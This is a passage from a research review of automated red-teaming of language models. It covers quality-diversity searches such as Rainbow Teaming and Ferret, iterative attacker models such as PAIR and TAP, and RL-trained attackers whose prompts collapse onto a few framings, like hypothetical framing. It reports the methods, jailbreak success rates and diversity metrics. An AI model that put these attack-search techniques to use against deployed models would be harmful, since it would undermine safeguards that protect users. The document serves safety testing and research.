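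The filter is a partial solution. It compares each candidate only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can still be nearly identical. Like self-BLEU, it also misses paraphrases.

If near-copies of one prompt work for ten risk categories, the target probably has a weakness that doesn't depend on the topic. A developer should then count one weakness, even though the prompts fill ten cells.

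### Adding memory or more prompts to a cell

Rainbow Teaming deletes a prompt when another replaces it. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives each cell a memory of its last three successful prompts. A separate model comments on how well each one worked. The mutator receives these prompts and comments when it adapts a new prompt to the cell's attack style.

On a grid of 11 risk categories and ten styles, this raised the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 54% to 74%. Some categories changed far more than others, with successful prompts rising from three to nine out of ten for privacy and from none to seven for specialised advice. Toh and colleagues also report that successes became more evenly spread over the risk categories, with evenness, calculated like the normalized entropy described earlier, rising from 0.89 to 0.95. This measure can't show whether the prompts within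 a category use different attacks.

Remembering more prompts did not always help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. The reason for such a large drop is unclear, and chance may explain part of it.

The 54% comes from Toh and colleagues' own rerun of Rainbow Teaming and is far below the original 92%. They attribute the gap to their mutator, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Their judge was also stricter than GPT-4, because it counted a response only if it violated the assigned risk category. An improvement over this baseline may not carry over to a search with a stronger mutator.

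*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) allows each cell to hold any number of prompts. The mutator writes 20 candidates for the chosen cell, a filter removes those that are too similar, and a judge scores the responses to the rest. The search stores every prompt whose response has more than a 0.6 probability of being unsafe. Scoring the responses to 20 candidates separately takes 20 judgments, whereas comparing each candidate with 100 stored prompts would take 2,000.

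After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus had stored 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus stores any candidate that passes the threshold, even if it is no better than the prompts already in its cell, so the archive is closer to a sorted record of everything that seemed to work than a collection of the best prompts. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger judge confirmed 71% of all stored prompts as successful, compared with 89% when Dang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.

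The size of the archive is also weak evidence of variety. The rule for adding a prompt doesn't compare it with those already in the cell, so one cell can collect many similar prompts. Self-BLEU was too slow to calculate for the whole archive, so Dang and colleagues measured diversity on the version with one prompt per cell, which leaves out thousands of prompts. On Ministral, that version scored 0.84 (1 − self-BLEU), the same as Rainbow Teaming.

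*RedTWIZ* (2025) keeps a 10 by 10 grid but stores a set of prompts for a whole conversation in each cell. The prompts are meant to make the target write malicious code.

### Does a prompt belong in its cell?

If a mutator applies a category wrongly, the grid can look varied even though many of its prompts are in the wrong cells. Pala and colleagues provide the best evidence on this problem because they count successes in two ways. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, a response counts only if it violates the risk category assigned to the prompt, while with GPT-4 any unsafe response counts.

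The table gives their results for Llama 2-chat 7B. Ferret is their own method, which they tried with several ways of scoring candidates.

| Method | Violates the assigned category (Llama Guard 2) | Any unsafe response (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, scored by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, scored by a trained reward model | 95% | 95% |

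In the violent crimes row of the Rainbow Teaming grid, GPT-4 judged nine of the ten responses unsafe, but Llama Guard 2 found none that violated that category. The two judges may disagree about some responses, but a filter that removes candidates from the wrong category raised the first measure by 40 points while the second fell, which suggests that misplaced prompts caused much of the gap. The filter itself uses Llama Guard 2, so the 89% is probably too favourable.

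The original experiments had no such gap. On the same target, Samvelyan and colleagues measured 95% with an earlier version of Llama Guard, which also checked the assigned category, and 92% with GPT-4. Pala and colleagues used a mutator one-tenth the size in their rerun, and they attribute part of the problem to its smaller size.

Ferret generates several candidates for the target cell in each round, removes those in the wrong category and ranks the rest. The best one is then compared with the cell's current prompt to decide which stays. On the first measure, most of Ferret's advantage over Rainbow Teaming comes from the category filter, which alone raises the success rate from 49% to 89%. Ranking by the reward model, which Pala and colleagues trained on 24,000 pairs of prompts, adds six points on top of filtering on that measure and 14 on GPT-4's. Ferret also reached 90% on the first measure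 in 299 minutes, compared with 352 for Rainbow Teaming with the filter.

The search overfitted to Llama Guard 2 when that model did the ranking, and Samvelyan and colleagues saw similar overfitting when they tested score-based selection. Llama Guard 2 counted all ten prompts for specialised advice as successes, while GPT-4 counted three of them.

Ferret checks the risk category but not the attack style, so a prompt in the role-play column may not involve any role play. A search can instead label prompts after generating them, as ordinary MAP-Elites does. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a language model to score each prompt's features and place it in a grid of 625 cells. But the labelling model can also make mistakes, and a misplaced prompt may then replace one that belonged in the cell.

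### Searching over strategies

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) avoids most of the labelling problem by evolving a description of the attack instead of its wording. The description lists a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a persona and a way of encoding the text. Fixed templates turn this description into a prompt. A mutation might replace one strategy with another, much as Sorokin and colleagues' search changes one feature of a request to the car assistant.

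The grid combines six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, which gives 216 cells. The strategy and encoding come from the description, so no classifier is needed to identify them, and a tester can see which combination worked. But the search can't discover a strategy outside the six.

The search filled only 36 cells, or 16.7% of the grid. It ran for up to 30 generations of 30 candidates each, and coverage stopped growing after about 20 generations. Mitra interprets this plateau as convergence. Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill, since fixed templates can't necessarily produce every combination of length, strategy and encoding.

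The scoring is crude. The judge looks for typical refusal phrases and gives 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an unclear response and 1 for compliance. The best score on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.8, a value the paper lists in its settings but doesn't define. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy's best score was 0.4. The model tended to acknowledge the request and redirect the conversation without clearly refusing, so the search was stuck on a plateau.

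Every prompt contained the same placeholder, a request for help with something unspecified and harmful. This kept dangerous content out of the experiment, but it also meant that a response could avoid the refusal phrases without giving useful help. The maps show which framings changed the form of the response, but they are much weaker evidence about which framings would produce harmful information.

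### The cost of choosing the cells by hand

Every extra feature multiplies the number of cells. Adding a third feature with ten values to Rainbow Teaming's grid would turn 100 cells into 1,000, and the same query budget would allow only a tenth as many attempts per cell. A coarse grid takes fewer queries to fill but can hold fewer different attacks.

Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both describe the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest finding features automatically. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that grade reasoning, also acknowledges that its 5 by 5 grid doesn't cover every possible failure.

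Red teamers could at least check their categories the way Zohdinasab and colleagues checked the features of handwritten digits. Several people would label the same sample of prompts by attack style without seeing the assigned cells. If they can't agree on what counts as emotional manipulation, for instance, a full column of prompts in that category is weak evidence about the target. If they agree with each other but not with the grid, the categories may be sound and the problem is probably the mutator.

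## How do attacker models work, and why do trained ones converge on a few attacks?

An attacker model stores what it has learned in its conversation or its weights, instead of in a population or an archive. An attacker that only follows instructions, without further training, starts over with each new goal. If the tester trains its weights, whatever worked on one goal affects the prompts it writes for all the others, so it can end up writing nearly the same attack every time.

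### Attackers that follow instructions

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker model reads a goal and a set of instructions, and writes a prompt.
2. The target responds.
3. A judge decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If it failed, the attacker reads the prompt, the response and the verdict, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

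The target treats each prompt as the start of a new conversation, while the attacker can see all its earlier attempts. Every failed attempt gets the same verdict, but the target's response may hint at why it failed. Suppose the goal is to make the car assistant ignore a minimum rating, and the assistant replies that it found no Italian restaurants rated 4 or higher. The attempt failed, but the reply shows that the assistant applied the minimum rating, so the attacker can try mentioning it less clearly. A genetic algorithm that receives only a score of zero can't use this information. If the target always gives the same short refusal, though, PAIR gets little more information than the genetic algorithm does.

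Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt, and that each further attempt added less. In conversations of more than 50 attempts, results got worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Chao and colleagues therefore run 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per goal. The conversations use three sets of human-written instructions, based on role play, logical argument and appeals to authority, so much of PAIR's variety comes from these instructions and from starting again.

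*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with branching and pruning. In its method, TAP, the attacker writes four rewrites of each prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model removes rewrites that have drifted from the original goal, the target responds to the rest, and the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10. If no response gets a 10, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. For example, ten prompts produce 40 rewrites, and if the evaluator removes eight, the target receives 32. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at every step.

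Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP with parts removed on 50 goals, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of the goals with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, and it used more queries (33.1) because the team repeated the search up to 40 times per goal to make up for the missing branches. Without the check for off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and used 55.4 queries. Off-topic prompts wasted queries and could fill all ten places for the next round. The difference between 84% and 72% is only six goals, so the check's effect on success is much less certain than that of branching.

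TAP's selection step resembles the survival step of a genetic algorithm, and the ten surviving prompts can all descend from the same parent. But TAP stops at the first success and starts the next goal with an empty conversation, so any loss of variety lasts only one goal.

### Training the attacker

Training can make an attacker far more successful than instructions alone. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same instructions before and after training, and measured how often a single prompt succeeded against GPT-4.1 on a standard set of harmful goals. The success rate rose from 33% to 79.5%. Another version of the model, which had lost its tendency to refuse but had not been trained to attack, reached only 25.5%, so willingness to write attacks is evidently not enough to make a model good at it.

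In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes prompts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write prompts like those that earned high rewards. A common objective is to maximise

*J* = E[*R*(*y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the attacker, which gives each possible prompt *y* a probability, and π₀ is the base model it started from. *R*(*y*) is the average score that the judge gives to the target's responses to *y*, and E[*R*(*y*)] is its average over the prompts that the attacker writes. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero if the attacker still behaves exactly like the base model, and the weight β determines how much drift costs.

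Without the penalty, the objective doesn't reward variety. If one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, the attacker maximises its average reward by always writing the better one. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason such attackers produce a single high-reward prompt most of the time.

With the penalty, the best possible attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

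π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

Suppose the base model was equally likely to write the 50% prompt and the 49% prompt. When the attacker writes one of the two, it should produce the better one about 52% of the time if β is 0.1, but 88% of the time if β is 0.005. With a weak penalty, a difference of one percentage point can therefore make the attacker strongly favor one prompt.

A strong penalty has a cost too. *PISmith* (2026) splits the divergence into two parts:

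KL(π ‖ π₀) = −*H*(π) + *H*(π, π₀).

The entropy *H*(π) is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts, so the penalty encourages variety. The cross-entropy *H*(π, π₀) is high when the attacker generates prompts that the base model would rarely generate. The penalty discourages these prompts, even though a general-purpose model is a poor guide to attacking and they may include the most effective ones.

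### Early evidence of collapse

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, one of the first studies of trained attackers. Their attacker wrote opening questions for a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The attacker and the chatbot were based on the same underlying model. The team first collected half a million questions from the untrained attacker, then fine-tuned it on the successful ones, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning, weighting the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α.

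| Attacker | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher is more repetitive) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.7% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 0.84 |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if they were invisible often drew an offensive reply. The change was also abrupt, with the success rate doubling and self-BLEU rising from 0.52 to 0.79 when α was lowered from 0.40 to 0.35. Questions written by paid human testers drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time and had a self-BLEU of 0.49, so the attacker with the strongest penalty did about as well as people on both measures.

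Collapse can also produce text that no user would write. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) rewards its attacker for varied prompts. When the researchers removed that part of the reward, the prompts became very similar, and one printed example consists only of the words "would" and "you", repeated in different orders.

Ma, Yang and colleagues blame collapse partly on training against a target that never changes (*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, 2023). In their example of an attacker trained this way, 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. They argue that an attacker must keep finding new attacks if the target learns to resist the old ones. The comparison by Liu, Jiang and colleagues described earlier supports this, since their attacker used a wider range of tactics when the target was also learning. Two studies from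 November 2026 tested whether *co-training*, in which attacker and target take turns to learn, is enough to prevent collapse.

### Sixteen attacks on one goal

Both studies train the attacker with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and each prompt's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of its group. The *group-relative advantage* of prompt *i* is

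*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes each word of a prompt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With 16 prompts and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are as follows:

| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
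|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone successful attack gets a very large advantage, whether it exposed a real weakness or got a lucky response. Every word in the attack shares the credit, including words that had nothing to do with its success.

If all 16 prompts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This is GRPO's version of a plateau, and if each prompt has a 1% chance of success, it happens to 85% of groups. The attacker then has to keep sampling until a prompt works. The advantages are also zero when all 16 succeed, even if the prompts are near-copies, so once an attacker has found one reliable attack, training doesn't push it to find others.

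GRPO usually limits how far one update can move the attacker. In both November studies, the main part of the objective stops rewarding increases in a word's probability once it has risen by 20% in an update. These increases compound across updates, so 24 increases of 20% would raise a probability of 1% to nearly 80%.

### Three training runs

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reported that its GRPO attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this result with a different target and a simpler reward, and tracked how variety fell during three co-training runs.

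The attacker was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 goals. A classifier marked every response as a success or a failure, and this verdict was the only reward. After every two attacker updates, the target trained on some of the successful prompts and learned to prefer a short refusal. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. The attacker's instructions didn't mention any strategies, so they can't have steered it towards a particular one.

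After each update, the attacker also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other goals, and Tava used these to measure *attack diversity retention*:

retention after *u* updates = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0).

Here *d*_b(*u*) is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two prompts for goal *b*, and the sums run over the goals. A retention of 1 means the prompts are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 over the 24 updates, a retention of 0.60. The metric compares only prompts for the same goal, so an attacker can't score well just because the goals cover different topics.

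Tava also drew a separate set of prompts for each of three formal checks. In the table, first-attempt success is the share of goals for which the attacker's first prompt succeeded against the original, untrained target.

| Run | Retention after 8 updates | After 16 updates | After 24 updates | First-attempt success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
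| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming much more successful, but in two of the runs the spread increased at first. Retention in run 1 reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and in run 2 it reached 1.66 after two. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that training makes attackers more varied. The cause of the rise is unknown, but the earliest updates relied on only 40 to 82 successes among 1,536 prompts, so chance may have pushed the attackers in unusual directions before they settled.

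Part of the later fall occurred because the prompts grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. Longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, even before training. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The 95% intervals were all below 1, so the prompts did become more alike, but none lay entirely below 0.75.

The attackers also changed strategy. An automatic labeller sorted the successful prompts into seven families. *Hypothetical framing*, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. After the last update, this family made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other families each had at least 17%. Retention was almost the same in both runs, so the prompts in run 3 must have become more alike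 within their families. A tester who only counted the strategies in use would have missed most of the loss in that run.

Tava stopped the runs after seeing that retention had fallen clearly below 0.75 in each one. Stopping then can make the final figures look more certain than they are. The three runs also used the same 26 test goals. Because every run trained the target, the study couldn't show whether a changing target made the narrowing better or worse.

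### Looking for the cause

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three new runs with the same starting models and random seed. One repeated the co-training, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-training | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
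| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate per prompt after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate per prompt after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

After 12 updates, the attacker trained against a frozen target had lost half its spread, while the co-trained attacker had lost only about a tenth, as expected from the argument for a moving target. By update 24, the difference had almost disappeared (0.033, with a 95% interval that includes zero). Training the target therefore delayed the loss of spread but didn't prevent it.

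The gap at update 12 is probably larger than is typical. Retention at that point was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in the three earlier co-training runs, so the new run narrowed unusually slowly. Using the average of all four co-training runs reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.27. The co-trained and frozen runs also had identical settings until the first target update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 just before it. With one seed per condition, chance could explain part of any difference between them.

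The result also doesn't rule out that a stronger target would keep an attacker's prompts varied. Each update of the target took only about 12 training steps, and the attacker still succeeded with 57% to 65% of its training prompts near the end, so it never had to abandon the attacks it used most. Liu, Jiang and colleagues may have found a larger benefit because their target learned faster, but they also used a different training method and different measures of diversity, which makes the two results hard to compare.

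Halving the learning rate mostly slowed both the rise in success and the loss of variety. The attacker kept nearly all its variety for 12 updates, but only 16% of its prompts succeeded at that point. Once more than half succeeded, its retention of variety was about 0.71.

Tava found little support for two other explanations for the loss of variety, the random selection of training prompts and a few very large updates. Each update trains on a random selection of at most 512 prompts, but the selected prompts were as varied as the rest. The attacker with the halved learning rate lost variety without any very large updates. Prompt length again explained part of the loss, since adjusting for it raised the final retention to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84.

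A metric based on shared words would not have detected the narrowing. Tava also measured how many three-word sequences the prompts for one goal had in common, and this overlap barely changed in any run. These attackers kept varying their wording as their prompts became more alike in meaning, whereas Perez and colleagues' attacker repeated its wording closely enough for self-BLEU to detect it.

### How a small advantage turns into concentration

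In all three runs, some kinds of prompt kept working better than others from one round to the next. Tava matched each new prompt with the most similar prompt for the same goal from the previous round. New prompts whose match had succeeded were successful 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new prompts. This advantage appeared with a frozen target and did not shrink noticeably after the target had trained on earlier successes.

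Prompts with the most common opening (their first four words) also succeeded more often, by 5 to 16 percentage points. In the co-trained run, this opening accounted for 7% to 16% of prompts in updates 7 to 11 but 83% to 88% in the last four updates. The attacker almost stopped using other openings because they worked slightly less often. Over the last six updates, prompts with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for prompts with the common one.

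The group-relative advantage helps explain this. Between updates 7 and 12, the common opening succeeded about 35% of the time and the alternatives 21%. If a tenth of the prompts use the opening, the average success rate is 22%, and the average advantages are roughly +0.30 for the opening and −0.03 for the rest, so training mainly promotes the opening. Later, when 85% of the prompts use it, the average success rate is 60.5%. The average advantages are then about +0.03 for the opening and −0.17 for the alternatives, so training mainly suppresses the alternatives, even though they still succeed more than half the time. In the advantages that Tava recorded in the co-trained run, the opening likewise gains first and the alternatives lose later.

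A simple calculation shows how quickly an attacker model can converge on one kind of prompt. Suppose two kinds of prompt succeed 35% and 21% of the time, and each round consists of copies of the previous round's successes, in proportion to their number. The ratio of the better kind to the other then grows by a factor of 35/21, or 1.67, in every round. If the better kind starts at 10% of the prompts, it reaches 87% after eight rounds. Nothing slows this down, because the reward depends only on success and not on variety.

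The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful prompts more likely, and no run used a different reward. In the three earlier runs, the families that were overrepresented among the successes hardly grew faster in the next round than the others (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.15). An attacker that keeps writing one kind of prompt may get better at it, so the concentration could partly explain the higher success rate. With a single judge, it is unclear whether the favoured prompts exploited a weakness in the target or a bias in the judge. The retention figures come from one embedding model, and another might give different figures.

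### Is this premature convergence?

Mode collapse resembles the premature convergence of a genetic algorithm, since slightly better candidates crowd out the rest in both cases. But when a genetic algorithm's population loses variety, the mutator that writes new prompts is unchanged, so the tester can add fresh candidates and continue. In a trained attacker, the model that writes the prompts has itself narrowed, so new samples come from the same small range. In the co-trained run, the attacker also came to use much the same pattern for every goal, which reduced the average distance between prompts for different goals from 0.232 to 0.136. Restoring an earlier copy of the attacker's weights would bring back the variety, but also the lower success rate.

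The attacker model can still produce the lost strategies, since a language model gives almost every prompt some small probability. But if a strategy now appears once in 1,000 prompts, a group of 16 will contain it less than 2% of the time, so training can rarely reward it even if it works.

A trained attacker can collapse onto a single attack even after it has found the best one, because always using that attack maximises a reward that counts only successes. A longer search may help a genetic algorithm that has settled too early, but more training on the same reward doesn't encourage a collapsed attacker to vary its attacks again.

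## What keeps a trained attacker diverse?

The most direct way to keep an attacker from settling on one attack is to reward it for novelty as well as success.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. They train the attacker to maximise

*J* = E[*R*(*y*) + λ₁*B*₁(*y*) + λ₂*B*₂(*y*)] + λ₃*H*(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

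The first and last terms are the usual reward and penalty. *B*₁ is the negative self-BLEU of a prompt against every prompt the attacker has written so far in training, and *B*₂ is the negative cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the embeddings of those earlier prompts. The entropy term *H*(π) rewards randomness, and the weights λ set how much each added term counts.

Suppose a familiar attack succeeds 60% of the time and has an average similarity of 0.9 to earlier prompts, while a new attack succeeds 50% of the time and has a similarity of 0.2. If the reward is the success rate minus 0.2 times the similarity, the familiar attack earns 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42 and the new one earns 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. The new attack earns more at first, but its similarity rises each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker eventually has to switch to a different attack.

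Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small language model, as the attacker. In one task, it added a few words to the start of a film review so that the target would continue the review with toxic text. The curious attacker drew about as many toxic responses as one trained without the novelty terms, and its prompts were more varied. Against two instruction-following models, it also drew more toxic responses. However, the study measured variety with self-BLEU and embedding distance, which the curious attacker had been trained to improve.

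Raising the sampling temperature increased variety less than the novelty terms did, and the entropy term had only a small effect on its own. Both make the attacker more random, but an attacker can choose randomly among the same few prompts forever. The novelty terms compare each prompt with those the attacker has already tried.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew responses the classifier labelled toxic from Llama 2-chat 7B, a model with extensive safety training, but at least some of these successes look like classifier errors. In the four examples in the paper's main text, the model politely declines to answer a harmless question for a confused reason, such as that college football is not a real activity. The classifier gave these replies toxicity scores between 51% and 94%.

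Three later studies used curiosity-driven training as a baseline and got worse results:

- Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found no successful prompts with it against Gemma-2b-it. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded with 98% of its prompts, although they were almost identical.
- Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, saw the success rate fall from 96% to 69% when they added novelty rewards, with large differences between runs. The average distance between prompts rose from 0.02 to 0.08, but the prompts still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.
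- Kwon and colleagues measured a drop in success from 92% to 37%, while the number of distinct attacks rose only from three to four.

All three studies proposed rival methods, so the researchers may not have tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method. But the baseline's need for tuning is itself a weakness. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights can depend on the model and the task, and that novelty dominates the objective if its weight is too high.

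### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues still reward the attacker for success, but they train it as a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The rewards add up to 1.8, so the attacker would use the first attack 0.9/1.8 = 50% of the time.

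| Attack | Reward | Maximiser | Proportional to reward | Proportional to reward¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 76% |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 24% |
| C | 0.1 | 0% | 6% | about 0% |

To reach these proportions, training minimises the *trajectory balance loss*,

(log *Z* + log π(*y*) − log *R*(*y*))²,

where π(*y*) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt *y*, and *Z* is a learned estimate of the total reward, here 1.8. The loss is zero when π(*y*) = *R*(*y*)/*Z*. If the attacker used attack A 90% of the time, the loss for A would be (log 1.8)², or about 0.35, and training would make A less likely even though it is the best attack. Training that only maximises reward has no such brake.

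The last column of the table shows that a proportional sampler can still concentrate on one attack. Lee and colleagues define the reward of a prompt as

*R*(*y*) = toxicity(*y*)^(1/β) × π₀(*y*)^(1/γ),

where the toxicity score comes from a classifier, and π₀(*y*), the prompt's probability under the base model, discourages unnatural text. A β of 0.1 raises the toxicity score to the tenth power, which already favours A over B by more than three to one. At 0.01, the attacker would use A almost exclusively. They also note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy, so the difference from the methods above is smaller than the first two columns suggest.

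β was hard to tune. In tests on Llama 2-chat 7B and other targets with safety training, the GFlowNet either lost much of its variety or found few successful attacks, depending on the value of β. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that scored above fixed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original base model to imitate the collection. All the collected prompts count equally, so a slightly better attack can't crowd out the rest. Because the collection spans the whole first stage, it can also include attacks that the GFlowNet later stopped generating.

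The next table shows the success rates of 1,024 prompts from each method, averaged over five runs. Every attacker trained only against Gemma-2b-it.

| Training method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| With novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85% | 27% | 52% |

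The full method's success rate on its own target was 13 percentage points lower, but its prompts worked far better on other models. Of the ten other models, the collapsed attacker's single prompt worked only on Mistral 7B, where it succeeded 91% of the time. A varied set of prompts is more likely to contain one that works on a given model. In the experiment on Llama 2-chat 7B, the imitation stage added only about two hours to a first stage of nearly 42 hours.

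Kwon and colleagues blame part of the GFlowNet's instability on *Z*. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, and a poor estimate of *Z* gives the attacker the wrong proportions to aim for. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares prompts in pairs instead:

[log(π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂)) − log(*R*(*y*₁)/*R*(*y*₂))]².

For attacks A and C, this loss is zero when the attacker writes A nine times as often as C. The total reward cancels out, and Kwon and colleagues prove that the best possible attacker is the same as before. They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since chance could explain the difference.

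Their third change concerns gibberish, which safety classifiers often score as moderately unsafe. Lee and colleagues discourage it by favouring prompts to which the base model assigns high probability. Kwon and colleagues look only at the least likely words in a prompt and set the reward to zero if these are too improbable. Prompts that pass this check are not penalised for being unusual.

They generated 1,024 prompts with each method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. Each group counts as one distinct attack.

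| Training method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| With novelty rewards | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The extra variety barely lowered the success rate, but most of it didn't come from the pairwise loss. In a separate comparison, an ordinary GFlowNet found 14 distinct attacks with the base-model term and 67 with the new rule for gibberish. Switching to the pairwise loss raised this to 108, and ignoring nearly equal rewards raised it to 121. The original GFlowNet therefore lacked variety largely because it kept the attacker close to a base model that was poor at writing attacks.

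The count of distinct attacks relies on embeddings, though, so it may reflect different topics more than different strategies.

### Separating the style from the goal

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI treat an attack's goal and its wording as separate problems. For the first, a language model writes a long list of goals, each with a criterion for success. A harmless example is the goal of making the target tell a user to exercise daily, with the criterion that the response "urges daily exercise". The attacker receives one goal at a time with a plain example of an attack, and another model checks whether the target's response meets the criterion. The attacker also gets a higher reward for staying close to the example, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct.

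Varied goals did not produce varied styles, because the attacker still tended to put every goal into the same kind of framing. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts, and each new one earns a reward for being different:

*R*_div = 1 − max sim(style(*p*ₜ), style(*p*)),

where *p* is the new prompt and the maximum runs over the earlier prompts *p*ₜ. To calculate the style, they find the directions in which the embeddings of the goals vary and remove those directions from the embedding of each prompt.

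For example, suppose an embedding has one number for topic and one for style. A slangy request for an Italian restaurant is (4, 1) and a polite one is (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, because the shared topic dominates. Removing the first number changes the similarity to −1, which makes the two requests opposites. Real embeddings don't separate topic from style so neatly, and what remains after removing the goals may include length or vocabulary as well as tactics.

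The parts of the reward are then multiplied:

*R* = *R*_success × *R*_example × *R*_div × *R*_length.

This reward multiplies its terms, so a failed prompt earns very little, whereas Hong and colleagues add theirs, which means a failed prompt can still earn a good reward for novelty. The last factor penalises long prompts because the attackers had learned to make their prompts look different by adding arbitrary text.

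The team tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, training three attackers for each version. The table below measures success using OpenAI's moderation model, except in the last column, which shows how often the response met the criterion for the goal given to the attacker.

| Method | Success rate | Distance between prompts | Distance in style | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
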